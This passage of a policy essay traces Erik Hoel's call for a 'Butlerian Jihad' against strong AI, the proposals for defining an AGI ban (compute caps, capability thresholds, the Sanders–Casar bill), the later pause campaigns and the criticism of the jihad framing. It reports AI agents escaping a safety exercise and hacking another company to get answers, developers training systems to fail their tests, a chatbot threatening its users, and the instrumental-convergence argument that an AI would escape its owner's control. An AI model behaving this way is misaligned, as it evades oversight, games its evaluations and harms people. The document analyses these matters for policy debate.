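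Grace's reply supports the position Hoel held by 2023 better than it supports his 2021 essay, because it relies on AI being dangerous to whoever builds it. Hoel's original objection was that strong AI is wrong in itself, and a machine can be wrong to make but perfectly safe to own. If it is safe, *d* is close to zero, the game is an ordinary arms race, and a government that doesn't share Hoel's moral view gains by ignoring the ban. He could hope for a shared revulsion like the one against cloning, but he would need it in every country able to build the machine.

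### What exactly would be illegal?

Later proposals mostly target superintelligence or AGI and leave out consciousness, the least testable part of Hoel's rule. But they still need to define the systems they would ban.

One approach is to ban any AI system that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 post by a lawyer interested in AI safety, objects that such a law can't take effect until the harm has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. The objection is slightly unfair, since a court could in principle decide beforehand that a system could cause extinction. But the two sides would call rival experts, there would be no agreed measure of the risk, and the company would keep building during the case.

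The post recommends copying the precise thresholds of nuclear arms control, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors treat that amount as enough for a possible bomb. Smaller amounts aren't necessarily harmless, but the threshold gives inspectors a quantity they can measure. For AI, the post suggests thresholds based on abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help or systematically deceive people. It predicts that companies would find ways around a limit on computing power.

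Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building AGI, prefers to regulate computing power. In *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the necessary chips, like plutonium, are scarce, expensive and hard to make, and that a handful of companies control the supply. He proposes a hard cap of 10^27 operations on the total computation behind any AI output, including training, and a speed limit of 10^20 operations per second. Chips could help enforce both limits by reporting their location, refusing to connect to chips outside an approved list, or ceasing to work when a regulator withheld permission.

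Such a cap comes closest to the fourteen-day rule for embryos. An inspector can apply it before the machine exists, which answers de Vries's objection about testing, and it gives rival governments something to verify. But Aguirre admits that computation is only a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk. Better methods could make the cap too high, and as chips got faster, ever smaller clusters would reach it. Computation is a worse proxy for what troubled Hoel, because an enormous weather model could exceed the cap while a human-like mind that ran efficiently would be legal.

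Aguirre doesn't expect the caps to stop AGI on their own. He would add strict liability for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, so that their developers would pay for harm even if no one proved negligence. A system that clearly lacked one of the three could qualify for milder treatment. This graded approach handles in-between cases like GPT-3 better than Hoel's two categories do. By 2023, Hoel had also come to support liability, as a way to make AGI less profitable. Liability deters companies that expect to still exist when damages are due, but it doesn't prohibit them from building AGI.

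A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would have halted the construction of new AI data centres, one of the targets Sanders has tried. Data centres are easy to find, but they serve weak AI as well as strong.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines all the other approaches. Alina Maria Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the act covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's cap, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could get up to twenty years in prison.

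In the summary that Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, the ban applied to systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The word "match" would cover human-level AI, which is roughly what Hoel meant by strong AI. Without it, a company could build a machine as able as a person. The clause about modification is a sensible response to developers who train a system to fail its tests.

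The bill's third device is a list of warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

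Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already have. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) supports the second claim with an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment.

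Going by the wording Reason quotes, the criticism is correct. Whether it counts against the bill depends on what one thinks of the existing models. Sanders and Casar believe these are already escaping control, so in their view a law that exempted them would fail to address the problem. But the ban on precursors, unlike the pause on advanced AI, is permanent, so a model might meet the new department's safety rules and still be illegal because it is good at research. Because the wording includes "possess", the ban would also apply to people who had only downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits.

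The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Until such agreements exist, it would bind only the American side of the AI race. In November 2026 Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. He would first need to define the term, which the original bill uses once without a definition, according to Reason.

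## How was the essay received, and how does it relate to later campaigns?

De Vries posted his reply, *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*, on July 4, 2021, four days after the essay. He ended by proposing to bring ethics institutes and the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI into the development of strong AI, instead of banning AI research. He expected developers to "create a number of freaks" along the way, but he was certain that future AIs would forgive people who had meant well and been careful. He didn't explain what would happen if a developer ignored the guidelines, which are only advisory.

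About twenty readers started discussions under the essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, and most were friendly. One wrote, "I never imagined a moral stance, rather than a utilitarian argument", and thought society might support one. The reader had good reason to think so, because people won't fear that AI will destroy humanity unless they believe engineers can build something that powerful, and many don't. A moral objection can also persuade people who expect human-like machines but not all-powerful ones.

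A later commenter thought no ban was possible but welcomed the "social pushback" that writers like Hoel would encourage, because it would lead to regulation. The commenter guessed that AI would generally surpass humans in the 2080s, and thought it would have to become more like us, by imitating brains and biological development, before it could be safe and ethical. If so, a ban on human-like minds would outlaw the safest kind of advanced AI while permitting kinds less like us. Hoel had doubted that a machine would come with a mammal's capacity for love, but the commenter proposed that engineers try to build something like it.

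The founder of an organisation that raises awareness of existential risk asked the most practical question, which was what to regulate. The founder saw nothing strange about regulating AGI, but rules on research or software seemed too easy to evade, and rules on hardware seemed difficult to introduce. Hoel answered that he was working on a piece defending ordinary government regulation, though it probably wouldn't be specific enough for someone who already thought about the subject a lot. He wanted to use his platform to win public attention first.

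### From a ban to a call for panic

In 2017 Hoel argued that superintelligence was impossible, using the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method can be best at every possible task. He inferred that an AI would get worse at some tasks as it improved at others, so general systems would lag far behind specialised ones. But general systems, in the form of language models, pulled ahead. In *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, Hoel later wrote that he had been wrong, because the theorem relies on assumptions that don't hold in the real world.

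Hoel had published *I am Bing, and I am evil* a week earlier, in February 2023, after Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened its users. He was alarmed that a large company had released a system it plainly couldn't control, and that a more capable successor could copy itself a million times if it escaped. He did not think Sydney itself could endanger the world.

The essay's main argument is about competition between species. About 300,000 years ago there were nine human species, and only ours survives. Hoel compared companies that build AGI to a tribe of Neanderthals welcoming *Homo sapiens* into their camp and looking forward to better hunting. He concluded that the public and the government, not corporations, should decide whether humanity has competitors.

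Hoel thought our ancestors "almost certainly killed" the Neanderthals, which is too confident, since researchers still debate the roles of violence, climate and interbreeding. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a species that loses its food to a rival dies out too. Extending the argument from animals to software is harder. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* competed because both had evolved to want the same things, and an AI may not want anything that we need.

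The follow-up essay offers an answer, known as instrumental convergence. If someone gives a superintelligent machine a goal, such as increasing a factory's output of paperclips, the most likely reason it would fail is that its owner changes the goal. The machine therefore has a reason to escape its owner's control, whatever its goal is. This fills the gap in the Neanderthal comparison if the machine would pursue its goal single-mindedly, but skeptics would dispute that it would.

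Hoel then told readers, "Right now, you don't need a plan. You just need to panic." He asked them to imagine being convinced of the dangers of climate change in 1970. They could have listed many reasons why countries would never cooperate, but he thought activism should come first and plans later. He had hated seeing climate activists throw soup at a van Gogh painting, but he came to think that some panic of this sort was necessary. He recommended throwing soup on OpenAI's doors, signed a petition to unplug Bing, and invited readers to join the Butlerian Jihad.

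The climate comparison is less encouraging than Hoel suggests. Climate activists helped win treaties and support for clean energy, but global carbon dioxide emissions were at a record high in 2025, fifty-five years after his imagined starting point. Hoel thought AI might pull far ahead of people within a decade, so a campaign against it may not have that long. Without a plan, the campaign's supporters would also struggle to tell a real concession from public relations.

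In his follow-up, Hoel claimed that activism had already worked, because OpenAI had published a statement soon after the stories about Sydney. He admitted, however, that the company had carefully avoided mentioning the controversy. The timing suggests a connection, but companies often prepare such statements well in advance, so it is hard to tell whether activism prompted this one.

By then Hoel had a plan, which was milder than his slogan. He wanted governments and the public to slow AGI research at the big technology companies through regulation, safety standards and criticism of every misstep. He also wanted companies to be legally responsible for what their AIs produce. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post, and Justice Neil Gorsuch had just suggested in a Supreme Court hearing that this protection doesn't cover text an AI writes. Hoel proposed that rich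 donors such as Elon Musk find a suitable lawsuit and pay to take it to the Court. That May, the justices decided the case they had been hearing without settling whether the protection covers AI text.

Between 2021 and 2023, Hoel's rhetoric became more urgent but his demand became weaker. He first used the Butlerian Jihad to stand for a law against a kind of machine. By 2023 he was using it to stand for public alarm, and the policy he asked for was a slowdown.

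Hoel took the argument to a wider audience on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast, in the episode *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023). They recorded the interview on March 6, and the episode came out on April 3. Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* summarises his main worry that a more intelligent AI might treat us as we treat wild deer. We don't hate the animals next door, Hoel said, but we'll build a parking lot over them "and they'll never know why". The comparison is easier to accept than a story about evil robots because it doesn't require AI to be malicious to be dangerous.

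In March 2024 Hoel published an essay in the *New York Times* about AI-generated text and images polluting human culture. He had raised this worry in the comments on his 2021 essay, saying he couldn't imagine what the internet would be like once bots produced most of it. In 2024 he proposed a "Clean Internet Act", modelled on clean-air laws, that might force companies to put hidden marks in their systems' output. This law would regulate existing AI, whereas the 2021 essay called for prohibiting a future kind. In his 2025 and 2026 essays on chatbots, he mainly discusses whether the systems are conscious, and it is unclear whether he would still ban human-like AI.

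### Who came first, and who influenced whom?

Others had called for restraint before Hoel, though one of his readers praised the jihad idea as novel. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that humanity should give up developing the most dangerous technologies, including intelligent robots. Metzinger published his proposed moratorium in February 2021. The slogan also predates Hoel's essay. Pinto (2015) asked *do we need a Butlerian Jihad?* after reading about deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and realising that computers would soon understand photographs better than people do.

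Calls to slow AI became more common after Hoel's essay. LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, has an index of posts called *Slowing Down AI*. It includes an April 2022 post by a user called lc and Grace's essay from December 2022. Two much more prominent appeals came out within about a week of each other in March 2023.

The first appeal was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, thought this far too little. In *TIME* he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary. In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, Ferguson wrote that the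 two appeals had the same motive, and that the only real difference was that Yudkowsky doubted anyone could devise international rules within six months, which Ferguson doubted too. But the letter's signatories also worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and a person can want a pause for those reasons without expecting extinction.

PauseAI, founded by Joep Meindertsma, began a couple of months later. Meindertsma and Barten, who argued jointly for a pause, describe it as a movement campaigning for one. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and the Sanders–Casar bill followed in September 2026.

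| Date | Call | Demand | Grounds | Documented link to Hoel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Hoel's essay | Ban on strong AI | Making it is wrong in itself | His own |
| March 2023 | Open letter | Pause of at least six months on systems above GPT-4 | Loss of control, propaganda, lost jobs | None known |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky in *TIME* | Indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs | Extinction | Hoel had cited Yudkowsky a month earlier |
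| From May 2023 | PauseAI | International pause until the most powerful AI is safe and under democratic control | Extinction and other harms | None known |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Extinction, loss of control, freedom and livelihoods | None known |
| September 2026 | Sanders–Casar bill | American ban on superintelligence and its precursors, and a pause on advanced AI | Loss of human control | None known |

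Only Hoel's 2021 essay treats building the machine as the main wrong. The signatories of the 2025 statement would allow superintelligence once it was safe and had public support, but meeting those conditions would not answer Hoel's original objection. The second condition does resemble his 2023 view that the public should decide whether to create rivals to humanity, but that idea is common in democracies, so the resemblance isn't evidence that they got it from him.

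The best evidence that people connected Hoel with the later campaigns is Cleo Nardo's *List of requests for an AI slowdown/halt* (Nardo, 2023), which includes an essay by Hoel alongside the open letter and Yudkowsky's article. Nardo posted the list on LessWrong in April 2023 and added Hoel's and lc's essays after a reader suggested them, probably MM Maas, whom the list credits. The exchange shows that at least one person collecting such appeals considered Hoel part of their history. But it took place after the open letter came out, so it can't show that he influenced the letter.

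Hoel's essays do show that people behind the later campaigns influenced him. In February 2023 he credited Yudkowsky with one of his analogies and cited an earlier open letter, from 2015, which the Future of Life Institute had also organised. He criticised Yudkowsky for sounding hopeless when Musk asked what could be done about AGI. Yudkowsky made specific demands in *TIME* the following month, but nothing shows that he had read Hoel's criticism, and he had plenty of other reasons to write.

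### Other people's jihads

People with quite different complaints have used the phrase "Butlerian Jihad". A 2023 article in Compact, an American political magazine, calls for an indefinite ban on advanced AI, mainly to protect jobs and social order. It invokes Dune and Samuel Butler but doesn't mention Hoel, though its proposed rule is close to his. Under this rule, the more general and human-like an AI is, the less permissible it should be, while specialised AI for data analysis, factories and scientific research could continue.

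*Compact* also makes an exception for defence, so that the United States can keep up with its rivals. This may be politically realistic, but it makes the ban much less simple than Herbert's commandment. The armed forces would keep developing AI, and civilian companies would have a reason to describe their projects as military. The article suggests that America and China might restrict military systems to narrow uses, as the nuclear powers manage some of their risks, but it offers no way to check whether either country had complied.

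The article defends the word "jihad" because it conveys how angry people may become when AI takes their work. In its scenario, office and factory workers unite against the companies that profit, in "a peaceful, pre-emptive reformation". Some people use the phrase more as a forecast. They expect AI to replace office workers before it produces benefits that ordinary people notice, and think mass unemployment could then provoke protests and sabotage. A person can predict this while hoping AI succeeds, so the phrase's popularity is a poor measure of support for a ban.

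Essayists have also used the phrase "Butlerian Jihad" to describe a mood. Roughly Daily, a blog, discusses Liam Mullally's *The Prospect of Butlerian Jihad*, which uses Herbert's revolt to examine growing hostility to technology. Dennis McDonald, in *Here Comes the Anti-AI Butlerian Jihad!*, applied the phrase to Hoel's *New York Times* essay. The essay reminded him of a college statistics course in which students did their sums on a roomful of deafening mechanical calculators, and he wondered whether avoiding AI would mean going back to that. Hoel's essay was about polluted culture, so the slogan made his position sound broader than it was. The second of the recent *Dune* films had opened four weeks earlier, and it may have done as much as Hoel's writing to bring the phrase to mind.

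### Did the word help?

After the conservative writer James Poulos published his book *Human Forever* in 2021, people kept asking him when the real Butlerian Jihad would come. In his reply, The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, he argues that holy war is a terrible model for dealing with AI, even AI that is badly out of control.

Poulos's main reason is historical. He writes that for about five hundred years Western rebels have treated their wars as so important that any means became sacred, and that this led to slaughter and better weapons. He thinks a war on machines would do the same. He also writes that humanity had to destroy Earth with nuclear weapons to win the war in *Dune*, but that happens in the prequel novels, not in Frank Herbert's own. His comparison of Islam with Christianity is unfair to Muslims, many of whom understand jihad mainly as a moral or spiritual struggle.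 The comparison is also unnecessary to his argument, since he condemns the crusades too.

As a Christian, Poulos prefers that people press the "off" button freely and be for humanity instead of against the machine. His criticism applies much more to the image of a war than to Hoel's proposal, which relied on ordinary law. But laws are compulsory too, so if Poulos wants people to switch the machines off only by choice, he has to explain what to do about a company that refuses.

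Another complaint is that the Butlerian Jihad is a poor image for a temporary halt, because the taboo in *Dune* is permanent. Invoking it makes a request for a pause sound far more extreme. This was less of a problem for Hoel in 2021, when he wanted a prohibition, than in 2023, when he used the same words to call for a slowdown.

One response to *I am Bing, and I am evil* was that it was really a call for violence. Hoel called the accusation "just flatly untrue" and compared his position to nuclear disarmament and climate activism, neither of which implies violence. He had also added a footnote to the original essay in which he described bombings and assassinations as immoral and said that violence always backfires.

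Hoel is right about what he advocated. Throwing soup at an office door is a nuisance and possibly a crime, but it isn't terrorism. But his claim that violence never works is too strong. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared campaigns to overthrow governments or expel occupiers between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. That supports his advice, but a desperate reader might still think violence is worth trying, so the moral objection in his footnote matters more than the tactical one.

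The suspicion is understandable, though. Hoel told readers that they should panic, that a few companies might cause human extinction, and that polite requests had failed. He then invited them to join a cause named after a war. He put his rejection of violence in a footnote, where many readers would miss it.

Yudkowsky's article gave the suspicion a more concrete basis. Poulos cites airstrikes on data centres as a "jihad-like" option that had become influential. Yudkowsky was asking governments to enforce an international agreement, not asking individuals to attack laboratories. Every legal ban ultimately rests on force, such as the prison sentences in the Sanders–Casar bill. But the word "jihad" makes it harder to distinguish state enforcement from private violence, because most English speakers associate it with private violence.

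Nobody has measured whether the title attracted more readers than it put off. Several commenters in 2021 enjoyed the connection with *Dune*, while one was wary of science-fiction writers who start moral systems and mentioned L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. The major campaigns chose "pause", "prohibition" and "ban" instead. These words are duller, but they describe what the campaigners want, and a senator can use them without having to explain the novel or clarify that no holy war is intended.
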